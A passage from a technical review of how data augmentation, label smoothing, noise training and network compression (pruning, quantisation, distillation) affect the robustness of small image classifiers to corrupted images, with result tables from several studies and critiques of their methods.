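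Hendrycks and colleagues tested sensitivity to fine detail by adding striped patterns to all the CIFAR-10 test images, one pattern at a time, and recording the error for each spacing and direction of the stripes. The standard Wide ResNet performed well on broad stripes, but its error exceeded 80% on fine ones, and the version trained with Cutout had a similar weakness. We can't tell from this test whether Cutout makes the weakness worse, because the Wide ResNet was the only one of the four networks whose error on corrupted images Cutout barely changed. Repeating the test on AllConvNet or the DenseNet would be more informative.

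### Softer labels for damaged images

If a patch covers most of a frog, a target of 1 for "frog" asks for more certainty than the picture supports. Adaptive label smoothing lowers the target as the damage increases. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, use this rule for Random Erasing:

$$\text{target for the correct class}=1-\varphi^2\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)$$

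where $\varphi$ is the share of the image that the patch covers. On CIFAR-100, the target is 0.99 when the patch covers a tenth of the image and 0.75 when it covers half. If nothing remains visible, it falls to 0.01, the probability of a correct guess.

Siedel and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-4, which is slightly too large to count as small, with nearly 6 million parameters. They varied how often Random Erasing was applied and how large its patches could be. Adaptive smoothing gave higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 than fixed labels at every setting, and its advantage grew as erasing became more frequent and more extensive, so it allows stronger erasing.

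The next table compares the methods' accuracies, using the best erasing settings for each. It also gives the standard deviation over five runs. "Corrupted" covers 19 common corruptions. TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen transformation to each image.

| Training | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips only | 73.87 ± 0.33 | 45.52 ± 0.61 | 58.83 ± 0.34 | 22.29 ± 0.69 |
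| Random Erasing | 75.69 ± 0.25 | 47.77 ± 0.48 | 60.52 ± 0.29 | 20.83 ± 0.73 |
| Random Erasing, adaptive labels | 76.21 ± 0.28 | 47.96 ± 0.60 | 60.05 ± 0.26 | 21.15 ± 0.53 |
| Random crops | 76.58 ± 0.21 | 46.10 ± 0.55 | 60.62 ± 0.18 | 21.95 ± 0.81 |
| Random crops, adaptive labels | 78.01 ± 0.33 | 43.49 ± 0.58 | 62.06 ± 0.57 | 19.96 ± 0.91 |
| TrivialAugment | 80.41 ± 0.14 | 63.97 ± 0.46 | 65.35 ± 0.42 | 31.68 ± 1.33 |
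| TrivialAugment, Random Erasing | 80.68 ± 0.14 | 64.39 ± 0.61 | 66.25 ± 0.47 | 31.40 ± 1.70 |
| The same, adaptive labels for erasing | 80.74 ± 0.20 | 64.58 ± 0.60 | 66.05 ± 0.40 | 31.67 ± 1.78 |

Siedel and colleagues found that ordinary Random Erasing raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images by 2.3 points, whereas Cutout clearly did harm in the experiment by Chun and colleagues. The fill may partly explain the difference, because Siedel and colleagues filled the erased rectangles with Gaussian noise, which exposes the network to some noisy pixels during training. They also used a different network and a baseline without random crops. On Tiny ImageNet, where they reused the CIFAR-100 settings, erasing improved accuracy on clean images but lowered it on corrupted images by about 1.5 points.

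Adding adaptive labels to Random Erasing raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 0.5 points, about three times the standard error of the difference, so the gain is probably real. The 0.2-point gain on corrupted images could easily be due to chance. When training also used TrivialAugment, adaptive labels made no clear difference to either score. Siedel and colleagues conclude that the method is worth using only when one kind of transformation dominates the training images, because varied transformations already regularise the network enough.

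Softer labels can lower accuracy on corrupted images. With random crops, adaptive labels raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.4 points but lowered corrupted accuracy by 2.6 points, and results on Tiny ImageNet were similar. When Siedel and colleagues applied strong smoothing to the transformations in TrivialAugment, in networks that also used random crops, corrupted accuracy fell from 62.55 ± 0.64% to 60.01 ± 0.65% on CIFAR-100 and from 31.02 ± 0.94% to 26.42 ± 2.05% on Tiny ImageNet.

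The amount of smoothing seems to matter more than whether labels are smoothed at all. Ordinary label smoothing with $\alpha=0.1$ gave 63.31 ± 0.46% and 32.56 ± 0.82% in the same two tests, slightly better than no smoothing. Siedel and colleagues suggest that very uncertain labels keep the network from learning to recognise strongly distorted objects. If the target for a heavily rotated truck is 0.6, the loss penalises confidence above that, even when the truck is still easy to recognise.

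## Training on noise and varied image transformations

In the experiments with adaptive labels, TrivialAugment improved accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images far more than Random Erasing did. Training a network on noisy, rotated or recoloured copies of its images often brings large gains on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. But these transformations can resemble the test corruptions, so a better score may mean that the network is robust to corruptions in general or only to those similar to its training transformations.

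### How the methods change the images

Noise injection adds a random number to every pixel value and leaves the label alone:

$$\tilde x=\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta),\qquad \delta\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and "clip" sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. With $\sigma=0.05$, a typical change is about 13 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, which looks like slight grain. Patch Gaussian adds noise only inside a square, so the network still receives clean detail from the rest of the image.

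AutoAugment searches automatically for sets of transformation pairs, such as a rotation followed by a change of contrast, with a probability and a strength for each step. A program proposes a set, trains a network with it, measures validation accuracy and uses the result to improve the next proposal. The search selects for clean accuracy, so any robustness to corruption is a by-product. TrivialAugment needs no search. For each image, it randomly picks one transformation from a list and a strength. Its usual list includes changes in brightness and contrast, which are also test corruptions.

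Hendrycks and colleagues designed AugMix for robustness and left out transformations that duplicate the test corruptions. It uses five geometric transformations, such as rotations and shifts, and four that alter colours. For each training image, it takes these steps:

1. It makes three copies and applies one to three random transformations to each.
2. It averages the copies, using random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1.
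3. It blends this average with the original image in a random proportion $m$.

$$\tilde x=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x)$$

Here $c_i$ is the chain of transformations for copy $i$. An AugMix image comes from a single photograph, unlike a mixup image, so an image of a frog keeps the label "frog".

AugMix also has a consistency loss. The network classifies the original image and two separately made blends, which gives three lists of probabilities, $p$, $p'$ and $p''$, with average $M$. The full loss is

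$$-\ln p_{\text{correct}}+\frac{\lambda}{3}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p''\,\|\,M)\big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)=\sum_k a_k\ln\frac{a_k}{b_k}$$

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 for the original image, 0.8 for one blend and 0.4 for the other. The average probability is 0.7, and the three KL terms are 0.116, 0.026 and 0.192. Their average, multiplied by the usual $\lambda=12$, adds 1.34 to the loss, while the ordinary term for the original image adds only 0.11. Most of the loss therefore comes from differences between the three predictions. The extra term would be zero if the network classified all three images as a truck with equal confidence, so the ordinary term is still needed to penalize wrong labels.

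### Broad patterns and fine detail

Any image is a sum of striped patterns, from broad ones (low frequencies) to fine ones (high frequencies). Photographs vary much more in their broad patterns than in their fine ones, but Gaussian noise adds equally to both, so it obscures fine detail first. A network trained on noise should therefore learn to rely on broad patterns. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) used this to explain why training on noise improved accuracy on images with noise or blur, which mainly affect fine detail, but reduced it on images with fog or low contrast, which disturb broad patterns.

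A classifier with two measurements of the label $y=\pm1$ illustrates the trade-off. The broad measurement is $3y$ plus random variation with variance 9, and the fine one is $y$ plus random variation with variance 1. Each would give 84.1% accuracy alone. The best weight for each measurement is its mean divided by its variance, so a classifier trained on clean data uses weights of 3/9 and 1/1. If training adds noise with variance 4 to both measurements, the weights become 3/13 and 1/5, and the fine measurement loses most of its influence.

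| Test condition | Trained on clean data | Trained on noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.1% | 89.2% |
| Noise, variance 4 on both measurements | 78.5% | 82.8% |
| Haze, variance 16 on the broad measurement only | 84.8% | 77.7% |
| Blur that removes the fine measurement | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Training on noise helps on noisy images but hurts on hazy ones. On blurred images, it shrinks the drop from clean accuracy from 8.0 to 5.1 points, but only because clean accuracy is lower. A CNN could gain more than this simple classifier, since a CNN may treat missing detail as evidence of another class. But in Chun and colleagues' experiment, noise training did not help with blur either.

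Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, tried to reduce reliance on fine detail without training on noise. They used ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, and only random crops and flips, so none of the test corruptions appeared in training. Each of the first three convolutional layers processes its input twice, once as usual and once after a filter has removed the high frequencies. The loss includes a penalty on the difference between the two outputs:

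$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{cross-entropy}}+0.2\sum_{\text{layers}}\mathrm{MSE}\big(\mathrm{Conv}(x),\mathrm{Conv}(x_{\text{low}})\big)$$

MSE is the mean squared difference. A kernel that responds strongly to fine stripes produces very different outputs for $x$ and $x_{\text{low}}$, so the penalty discourages such kernels.

They also tested a contrastive loss, which compares the network's internal descriptions of different images in a batch. If $f_i$ describes one frog and $f_p$ another, the loss for this pair is

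$$-\ln\frac{\exp(f_i\cdot f_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\ne i}\exp(f_i\cdot f_a/\tau)}$$

where the sum covers every other image in the batch and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls as the frogs' descriptions become more alike than those of a frog and a truck. The table also includes push-pull layers, an earlier design modelled on biological vision.

| CIFAR-10 test images | Standard | Frequency penalty | Contrastive loss | Push-pull layers |
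|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% | 82.6% |
| All 19 corruptions | 68.3% | 68.6% | 69.1% | 70.3% |
| Noise | 51.5% | 49.6% | 51.1% | 65.5% |
| Blur | 70.9% | 72.8% | 71.7% | 70.9% |
| Fog | 70.8% | 68.8% | 71.4% | 64.9% |
| Contrast | 53.8% | 52.6% | 54.6% | 49.7% |

The frequency penalty improved accuracy on blur and slightly reduced it on fog and contrast, as expected. Its 1.9-point loss on noise is odd because nearly all of it comes from impulse noise, where accuracy fell from 53.4% to 45.9%, while accuracy on the three other kinds of noise changed by at most 0.3 points. Ranabhat and colleagues suggest that the penalty suppresses useful detail, but that suppression should have affected the other kinds too. The trade-off between noise and fog is clearest with push-pull layers, which gained 14 points on noise and lost 6 on fog.

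The contrastive loss raised clean accuracy by 1.4 points and corrupted accuracy by 0.8, so it seems to have improved the classifier slightly in general rather than made it specifically resistant to corruption. It was meant to favour shape over texture, but Ranabhat and colleagues acknowledge that the network could also have learned backgrounds shared by images of a class. They report no repeated runs. Their standard network is also weak compared with Hendrycks and colleagues' Wide ResNet, which had a clean accuracy of 94.8% at a fifth of the size. Better training could easily change results this small.

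### How close training comes to the test

Even if a network never trains on the exact test corruptions, its training images may resemble them. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one kind of transformation, and tested them on motion blur. Shifts, shears and rotations lowered the error, while three colour transformations did not. None of the networks had trained on motion blur, but their training images consisted of overlaid copies, as in AugMix, and several overlaid copies of a shifted truck look like a blurred truck.

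To measure this resemblance, they took a network trained with ordinary crops and flips and used the values $\phi(x)$ in its last hidden layer as a description of image $x$. The effect of a transformation $t$ is the average change it makes to this description:

$$f(t)=\mathbb E_x\big[\phi(t(x))-\phi(x)\big]$$

The minimal sample distance between a training method and a corruption is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb E_c[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

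where $A$ is a sample of 100,000 transformations that the method can produce and $c$ runs over random versions of the corruption.

Minimal sample distance uses the closest match because an average can hide it. Suppose noise moves the description to the point (4, 0) and blur moves it to (0, 4). A method that applies each half of the time has an average effect of (2, 2), which is 2.8 away from both, but its minimal sample distance to each is zero because its training images include both effects exactly. An experiment supports using the minimum. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it, so a few close examples seem to be enough.

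They then trained a network on each of the 512 possible subsets of AugMix's nine transformations. For 12 of the 15 test corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Including solarisation, which inverts bright pixels, brought training closer to impulse noise and lowered the error on it, but did little for motion blur. Horizontal shifts helped with motion blur but did little for impulse noise. For brightness, distance and error were only weakly related.

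### How much of the gain survives on new corruptions

If resemblance explains part of the gain, the gain should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept, for each dataset, the ten whose effects were furthest from those of the original 15. The resulting benchmarks, ImageNet-C-bar and its CIFAR counterpart, include checkerboards, ripples, sparkles and coloured fringes. Mintun and colleagues set the severities so that an ordinary network makes about as many errors on the new corruptions as on the old ones, and fixed the selection before looking at results for any augmentation method.

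The CIFAR-10 experiments used a Wide ResNet with about 2.2 million parameters, so they are some of the best evidence on small networks. Gains are in percentage points, compared with the same network without the method.

| Network | Method | Error, original corruptions | Error, new corruptions | Gain, original | Gain, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | None | 27.0% | 27.1% | | |
| Wide ResNet | AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 7.6 | 6.1 |
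| Wide ResNet | AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 15.9 | 11.1 |
| Wide ResNet | Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| ResNet-50 | AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-50 | AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

On the new corruptions, AugMix kept 70% of its gain on the small network and 60% on ResNet-50, while Patch Gaussian kept a third and an eighth. The two methods look equally good on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is four points better on the new corruptions. So much of the benefit from varied transformations carries over to new corruptions, while most of the benefit from noise training is limited to corruptions that resemble noise.

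The frequency account helps to explain Patch Gaussian's mixed results. On the small network, it cut the error on fine-grained "blue" noise from 42.9% to 9.0%, but raised the error on "brown" noise, which consists mostly of broad patterns, from 27.2% to 30.1%. It also raised the error on coloured fringes from 42.9% to 59.5%.

The average over ten corruptions depends heavily on which ten are chosen. If blue noise and checkerboards were left out, ResNet-50's average error would be 57.4% with no added method, 57.3% with AutoAugment and 57.2% with Patch Gaussian. AugMix would still lower it a little, to 54.3%.

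The new corruptions do not seem to be harder for good networks in general. Mintun and colleagues tested five networks whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation, and these did not do consistently worse on the new corruptions. EfficientNet-B0, which has slightly more than 5 million parameters when built for ImageNet's classes, had an error of 55.7% on the original corruptions and 53.4% on the new ones.

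They advise treating corruptions like any other data and tuning a method on corruptions that look different from those in the final test. By this standard, Hendrycks and Dietterich's four extra corruptions are a weak safeguard, because they resemble the 15 in the test.

### A second comparison, with stylised images

In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison between old and new corruptions with more methods. They used the WideResNet-28-4 from the experiments with adaptive labels, which has nearly 6 million parameters. The noise they added in training did not include the kinds in the test sets. The table gives CIFAR-100 accuracies for the best of three runs.

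| Added training images | Clean | Original corruptions | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 48.1% | 46.7% |
| Random Erasing | 80.3% | 48.8% | 52.3% |
| Random Erasing, noise | 79.0% | 62.4% | 55.9% |
| Mixup, CutMix | 82.2% | 53.0% | 58.1% |
| AugMix | 78.8% | 63.0% | 58.3% |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9% | 65.0% | 58.6% |
| TrivialAugment, Random Erasing, noise | 81.8% | 71.2% | 61.3% |
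| TrivialAugment, stylised and synthetic images | 82.4% | 71.1% | 61.6% |

Adding noise to Random Erasing gained 13.6 points on the original corruptions but only 3.6 on the new ones, even though training didn't include the exact test noises. This agrees with the results for Patch Gaussian.

Mixup with CutMix is ten points behind AugMix on the original corruptions and almost level on the new ones. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where CutMix alone changed the mCE from 76.7% to 76.9% on the original corruptions but improved it from 79.4% to 76.4% on the new ones. The poor record of CutMix on corrupted images therefore depends partly on the choice of corruptions. The new set also favours some methods, because several of its corruptions, such as lines and checkerboards, cover parts of the picture, which is what erasing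 and patch methods prepare a network for.

The last row of the table is the method that Siedel and colleagues propose. It replaces about half of the training images with synthetic ones from an image generator and repaints some images in the style of random paintings. To repaint an image, a separate network first converts it into channels of numbers. Each channel then takes on the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the same channel in the painting:

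$$\text{new value}=\sigma_{\text{painting}}\,\frac{\text{value}-\mu_{\text{image}}}{\sigma_{\text{image}}}+\mu_{\text{painting}}$$

For example, a value one standard deviation above the image's mean becomes 5 if the painting's mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2. A decoder turns the channels back into an image with the frog's shape and the painting's texture, so the network can't rely on texture to recognise the frog.

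On CIFAR-100, this did no better than TrivialAugment with erasing and noise, which needs no image generator. On Tiny ImageNet, its accuracy was higher, at 49.3% against 40.3% on the original corruptions and 44.7% against 38.9% on the new ones. Stylisation made each epoch take 2.6 to 2.7 times as long, but the finished network is no larger or slower. Adding mixup and CutMix lowered both clean and corrupted accuracy, so even this network can have too much augmentation.

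### DistortionMix on mobile networks

The 2.2-million-parameter Wide ResNet evidently had enough capacity to learn from AugMix on CIFAR-10. *Enhanced Robustness in Image Classification through DistortionMix* (Fadhilah, Warsito and Faridah, 2026) tests networks designed for mobile devices. DistortionMix changes the contrast of 10% of the training images by up to half, adds Gaussian noise to another 10%, and turns 1% of the pixels black or white in another 10%. The remaining 70% get only the usual crops and flips. All the networks started from parameters trained on ImageNet and were tested on all 19 CIFAR-10-C corruptions at the highest severity.

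The parameter counts below are approximate and assume ten output classes. The last column estimates the corrupted accuracy expected from the gain in clean accuracy alone, assuming corruption divides the odds of a correct answer by the same factor with and without DistortionMix.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, without → with | Corrupted, without → with | Expected from clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
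| MobileNetV3-Small | 1.5 million | 85.8% → 89.9% | 58.3% → 67.2% | 67.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.2 million | 88.4% → 91.0% | 61.6% → 68.7% | 68.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 million | 88.7% → 91.9% | 60.5% → 68.1% | 68.8% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 4.2 million | 88.0% → 89.7% | 59.8% → 61.6% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 89.4% → 92.5% | 62.1% → 74.3% | 70.5% |

Clean accuracy rose in every row, so this mild augmentation did not exceed the capacity of the small networks. Their corrupted accuracy rose by up to 8.8 points, but this was about what their higher clean accuracy would predict, or less. Only ResNet-18's corrupted accuracy clearly exceeded the prediction, by 3.8 points. The prediction is rough, particularly for noise.

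The test also overlaps with the training, which used three of the 19 test corruptions (contrast, Gaussian noise and impulse noise) and noise similar to two others (shot and speckle noise). MobileNetV2 gained 7.0 points on average across all 19, so a gain of about 27 points on each of these five and none on the other 14 would produce the same average. Fadhilah and colleagues believe that the benefit extends to unfamiliar corruptions, but they report results for each corruption only for transformers.

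The rise in clean accuracy is suspiciously large for so little augmentation. Fadhilah and colleagues report conflicting learning rates and numbers of epochs, so the two versions may have differed in more than augmentation. Repeating the MobileNet runs with several seeds and reporting the accuracy for each corruption would show whether the method does more than prepare a network for noise.

### Small networks on ImageNet

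ImageNet is a harder test of capacity than CIFAR-10. MobileNetV2 has 3.5 million parameters, or 2.7 parameters per ImageNet training image, while the Wide ResNet has about 44 per CIFAR-10 image. Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with a modern recipe that includes TrivialAugment, mixup, CutMix, Random Erasing and label smoothing. The recipe also lengthens training from 90 to 600 epochs and changes the image size, learning rate and weight decay.

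They combined both kinds of training with their own method, Suppress and Diversify, which acts on the first stage of the network. Over the first few epochs, it compares each kernel's output on clean images with its output on copies with altered contrast and added noise. It keeps the half of the kernels whose outputs change least and replaces the rest with flipped or transposed copies of the kept kernels, with their input channels shuffled. It then freezes this stage while the other layers continue to train. The method does not change the network's number of parameters.

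| Network and training | Clean accuracy | mCE, original corruptions | mCE, new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, ordinary | 71.4% | 86.2% | 86.4% |
| The same, Suppress and Diversify | 71.6% | 84.9% | 86.6% |
| MobileNetV2, modern recipe | 72.1% | 86.1% | 82.0% |
| The same, Suppress and Diversify | 72.5% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 75.7% | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| The same, Suppress and Diversify | 74.5% | 72.4% | 78.2% |
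| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 80.7% | 66.5% | 66.1% |
| The same, Suppress and Diversify | 79.5% | 61.5% | 65.0% |

The modern recipe raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy by five points and improved its mCE on the original corruptions by ten points. MobileNetV2 gained 0.7 points of clean accuracy, and its mCE barely improved on the original corruptions but improved by 4.4 points on the new ones. Varied augmentation did not reduce the small network's clean accuracy, at least with over six times as many epochs, but it helped the small network much less than the large one. This is consistent with MobileNetV2 having little spare capacity on ImageNet. The recipe may also be too strong for it, and a weaker version, or distillation from a robust larger network, could work better.

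Suppress and Diversify then improved MobileNetV2's mCE on the original corruptions by 7.6 points without adding parameters, so capacity is not the whole explanation. Much of the gain came from pixelated images. MobileNetV2 trained with the modern recipe alone had a corruption error of 115.6% for pixelation, meaning it misclassified about 83% of those images. Suppress and Diversify lowered that rate to about 58%. MobileNetV2's clean accuracy also rose slightly, whereas ResNet-50's fell by more than a point.

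The contrast changes and noise used to select the kernels are also test corruptions, although the network never trains on the altered copies. In tests on ResNet-18, Yang and colleagues selected kernels with other transformations instead. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was 32.9% without the method, 34.9% with contrast and noise, 34.8% with broad, low-frequency disturbances and 33.8% with solarisation. Accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 37.6% across eight random seeds, so the method seems to help, but the differences between these choices may be chance. On the new corruptions, MobileNetV2's gain from the method was only half as large with the modern recipe, and it disappeared with ordinary training.

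The gains shrank further on real weather. Yang and colleagues applied the method to six networks that label every pixel of a street scene, all with a core about the size of ResNet-50. The standard score rose by an average of 4.1 points on artificially corrupted scenes, but by only 0.9 on real scenes photographed at night and in fog, rain and snow, and most of that smaller gain came from a single network. The network that gained most on artificial corruptions, 6.3 points, lost 0.2 points on the real scenes.

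## Pruning, quantisation and distillation

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a modern training recipe with varied augmentation helped ResNet-50 much more than MobileNetV2. A developer could therefore train a large network on varied images and then shrink it by pruning or quantisation, or use it to teach a small one by distillation. Reducing a network's capacity is also an old remedy for overfitting, because fewer or coarser parameters leave less room to memorise the training images.

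### How the three methods work

Pruning multiplies the weights $W$ by a mask $M$ of zeros and ones, which leaves $M\odot W$. Unstructured pruning can remove any individual weight, while structured pruning removes whole kernels. A layer with 64 input channels and 64 kernels of 3×3 has 36,864 weights. Unstructured pruning of half the weights leaves 18,432 in scattered positions, and an ordinary processor still multiplies by the zeros. Structured pruning of half the kernels in both this layer and the one before it leaves a smaller ordinary layer with 9,216 weights, which runs faster on any device.

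Engineers usually prune a network by removing the weights closest to zero, or the kernels whose absolute weights have the smallest sum. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) describes the common procedure, which is to train the network, prune it, retrain it to recover the lost accuracy, and repeat. Pruning regularises a network by limiting the functions it can represent, which is a disadvantage if the network already underfits.

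Quantisation stores each weight as a small whole number. With 8 bits, a simple version is

$$q=\mathrm{round}(w/s),\qquad \hat w=s\,q,\qquad s=\frac{\max|w|}{127}$$

If the largest weight in a layer is 0.635, the step $s$ is 0.005, and a weight of 0.0123 becomes 0.010. The 8-bit weights take a quarter of the space of 32-bit ones. Many devices also compute with 8-bit values between layers, which requires a fixed range for each layer. Engineers set these ranges using a sample of ordinary images, so a corrupted image can produce values outside them. The network replaces each such value with the nearest limit of the range.

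Rounding a network's weights after training changes them slightly without any further learning, so it hardly counts as regularisation. Quantisation-aware training rounds the weights during training, so the network learns with slightly wrong weights. This resembles training with weight noise and may favour flatter regions of the loss.

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to match the probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. The usual loss is

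$$\mathcal L=(1-a)\,\mathcal L_{\text{labels}}+a\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p^{\text{student}}\big),\qquad p_k=\frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{labels}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy, $a$ sets the balance and the temperature $T$ softens both sets of probabilities in the second term. The factor $T^2$ keeps the gradients of that term at a similar size when $T$ changes. Suppose the teacher's scores for a photograph are 6 for "frog", 3 for "cat" and 0 for "truck". With $T=1$, the probabilities are 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. With $T=4$, they are 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13, so the student also learns that this frog looks more like a cat than a truck.

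Distillation regularises much as label smoothing does, except that it softens the labels differently for each image. Like NetAug, it gives a small network extra guidance during training and leaves its final size and capacity unchanged.

### Students and pruned copies of a robust ResNet-50

Hoffmann, Agnihotri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards improving robustness of compressed CNNs*, tested whether these methods can pass on robustness. They used 100 ImageNet classes, with the matching parts of ImageNet-C and of ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions. The students were ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and MnasNet. With 100 classes, MobileNetV2 has about 2.4 million parameters and MnasNet about 3.2 million.

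The teachers were five ResNet-50s. One was trained in the ordinary way, three with AugMix, DeepAugment or both, and one partly on Instagram photographs. DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through an image-processing network with randomly altered weights.

In one experiment, the students trained only on clean images. The teacher trained with AugMix and DeepAugment gave the best results on corrupted images, lowering ResNet-18's average error from 50.7% by up to 12 points. The teacher's own error was about 21%, so the student gained around 40% of the difference in accuracy between them. Better clean accuracy doesn't explain the gain, because this teacher's students were no better on clean images than those of the other teachers. But a robust teacher did not always produce a robust student. The Instagram teacher was the best of the five on renditions, but its students were not.

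Training the student itself on AugMix and DeepAugment images had a much larger effect:

| Network | Training | Clean error | Corrupted error | Error on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 11.9% | 50.7% | 68.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Augmentation | 13.0% | 28.0% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Augmentation, distillation | 10.6% | 26.0% | 50.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | Ordinary | 12.3% | 54.7% | 69.2% |
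| MobileNetV2 | Augmentation | 13.2% | 30.4% | 56.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | Augmentation, distillation | 11.5% | 30.0% | 53.3% |
| MnasNet | Ordinary | 11.6% | 52.9% | 69.3% |
| MnasNet | Augmentation | 13.1% | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| MnasNet | Augmentation, distillation | 11.4% | 29.3% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Augmentation | 6.2% | 20.6% | 40.9% |

For MobileNetV2, augmentation alone closed 71% of the gap to ResNet-50 on corrupted images. Adding distillation lowered the corrupted error by only another 0.4 points, which could be chance. However, augmentation had raised the clean error of all three students by about a point, and distillation more than reversed that increase. It also lowered their errors on renditions by around three points. A developer who wants strong augmentation without losing clean accuracy therefore has a good reason to add a teacher.

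Pruning did even better than distillation. Hoffmann and colleagues removed half the weights of the augmented ResNet-50, leaving 11.1 million, about as many as ResNet-18 has. Its error on corrupted images rose only from 20.6% to 20.8%, while the distilled ResNet-18 had an error of 26.0%. Part of this advantage may come from the data. The pruned network probably started from one of the teachers, which had trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas ResNet-18 trained on 100.

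For heavier pruning they adapted Hydra, which gives each weight a score and, for one phase of training, uses back-propagation to adjust the scores instead of the weights. The lowest-scoring weights are then removed, so the choice depends on the training loss rather than the weights' size. Including the augmented images in this phase lowered the error on corrupted images by 1.1 to 1.9 points. Hydra removed 90% of ResNet-18's weights with little loss of robustness.

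Adding distillation to Hydra gave the best results for ResNet-18 at high compression. Hoffmann and colleagues call the two methods complementary. A likely reason is that pruning keeps features the larger network has already learned, while the teacher's soft targets help choose the right weights and retrain them, though they did not test this explanation. For MobileNetV2 and MnasNet, distillation improved Hydra's results on clean images and renditions, but Hoffmann and colleagues don't claim a gain on corruptions.

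### Where pruned networks lose accuracy

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) give the best-known warning about compression in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at each level of pruning, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. They looked for classes whose accuracy pruning had changed more or less than average, and for images on which it had changed the 30 copies' most common prediction.

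| Compression | Clean accuracy | Classes affected, of 1,000 | Images affected, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | | |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit whole numbers | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

Chance accounts for part of these counts. With 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 classes would appear to change even if none did. Even 16-bit storage, which barely alters a network, affected 58 classes and 2,019 images. Compared with 16-bit storage, 8-bit quantisation did little harm and 90% pruning did a lot.

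The images affected by 90% pruning were already hard for unpruned networks, which classified 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all test images. In a study with 85 people, 44% of the sampled affected images required distinguishing between very similar classes, compared with 9% of other images. But 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so not every changed prediction was a new mistake. Hooker and colleagues conclude that networks use much of their capacity for rare and unusual examples, and that pruning therefore harms performance on those examples most.

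They also tested the pruned networks on corrupted images. The last column below gives the accuracy expected from the drop in clean accuracy alone, assuming pruning divides the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on clean and corrupted images.

| Test images | Unpruned | 70% pruned | 90% pruned | Expected at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 69.5% | 67.5% | 64.1% | 64.7% |
| JPEG compression | 65.8% | 63.5% | 60.6% | 60.7% |
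| Fog | 56.2% | 54.5% | 50.4% | 50.8% |
| Defocus blur | 49.8% | 47.5% | 44.7% | 44.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 42.0% | 32.9% | 40.2% |
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 37.9% | 25.3% | 37.1% |

Almost all the damage beyond the ordinary loss of accuracy was on noise. For the nine other corruptions in the detailed results, including five not shown here, accuracy at 90% pruning was within about one percentage point of the estimate.

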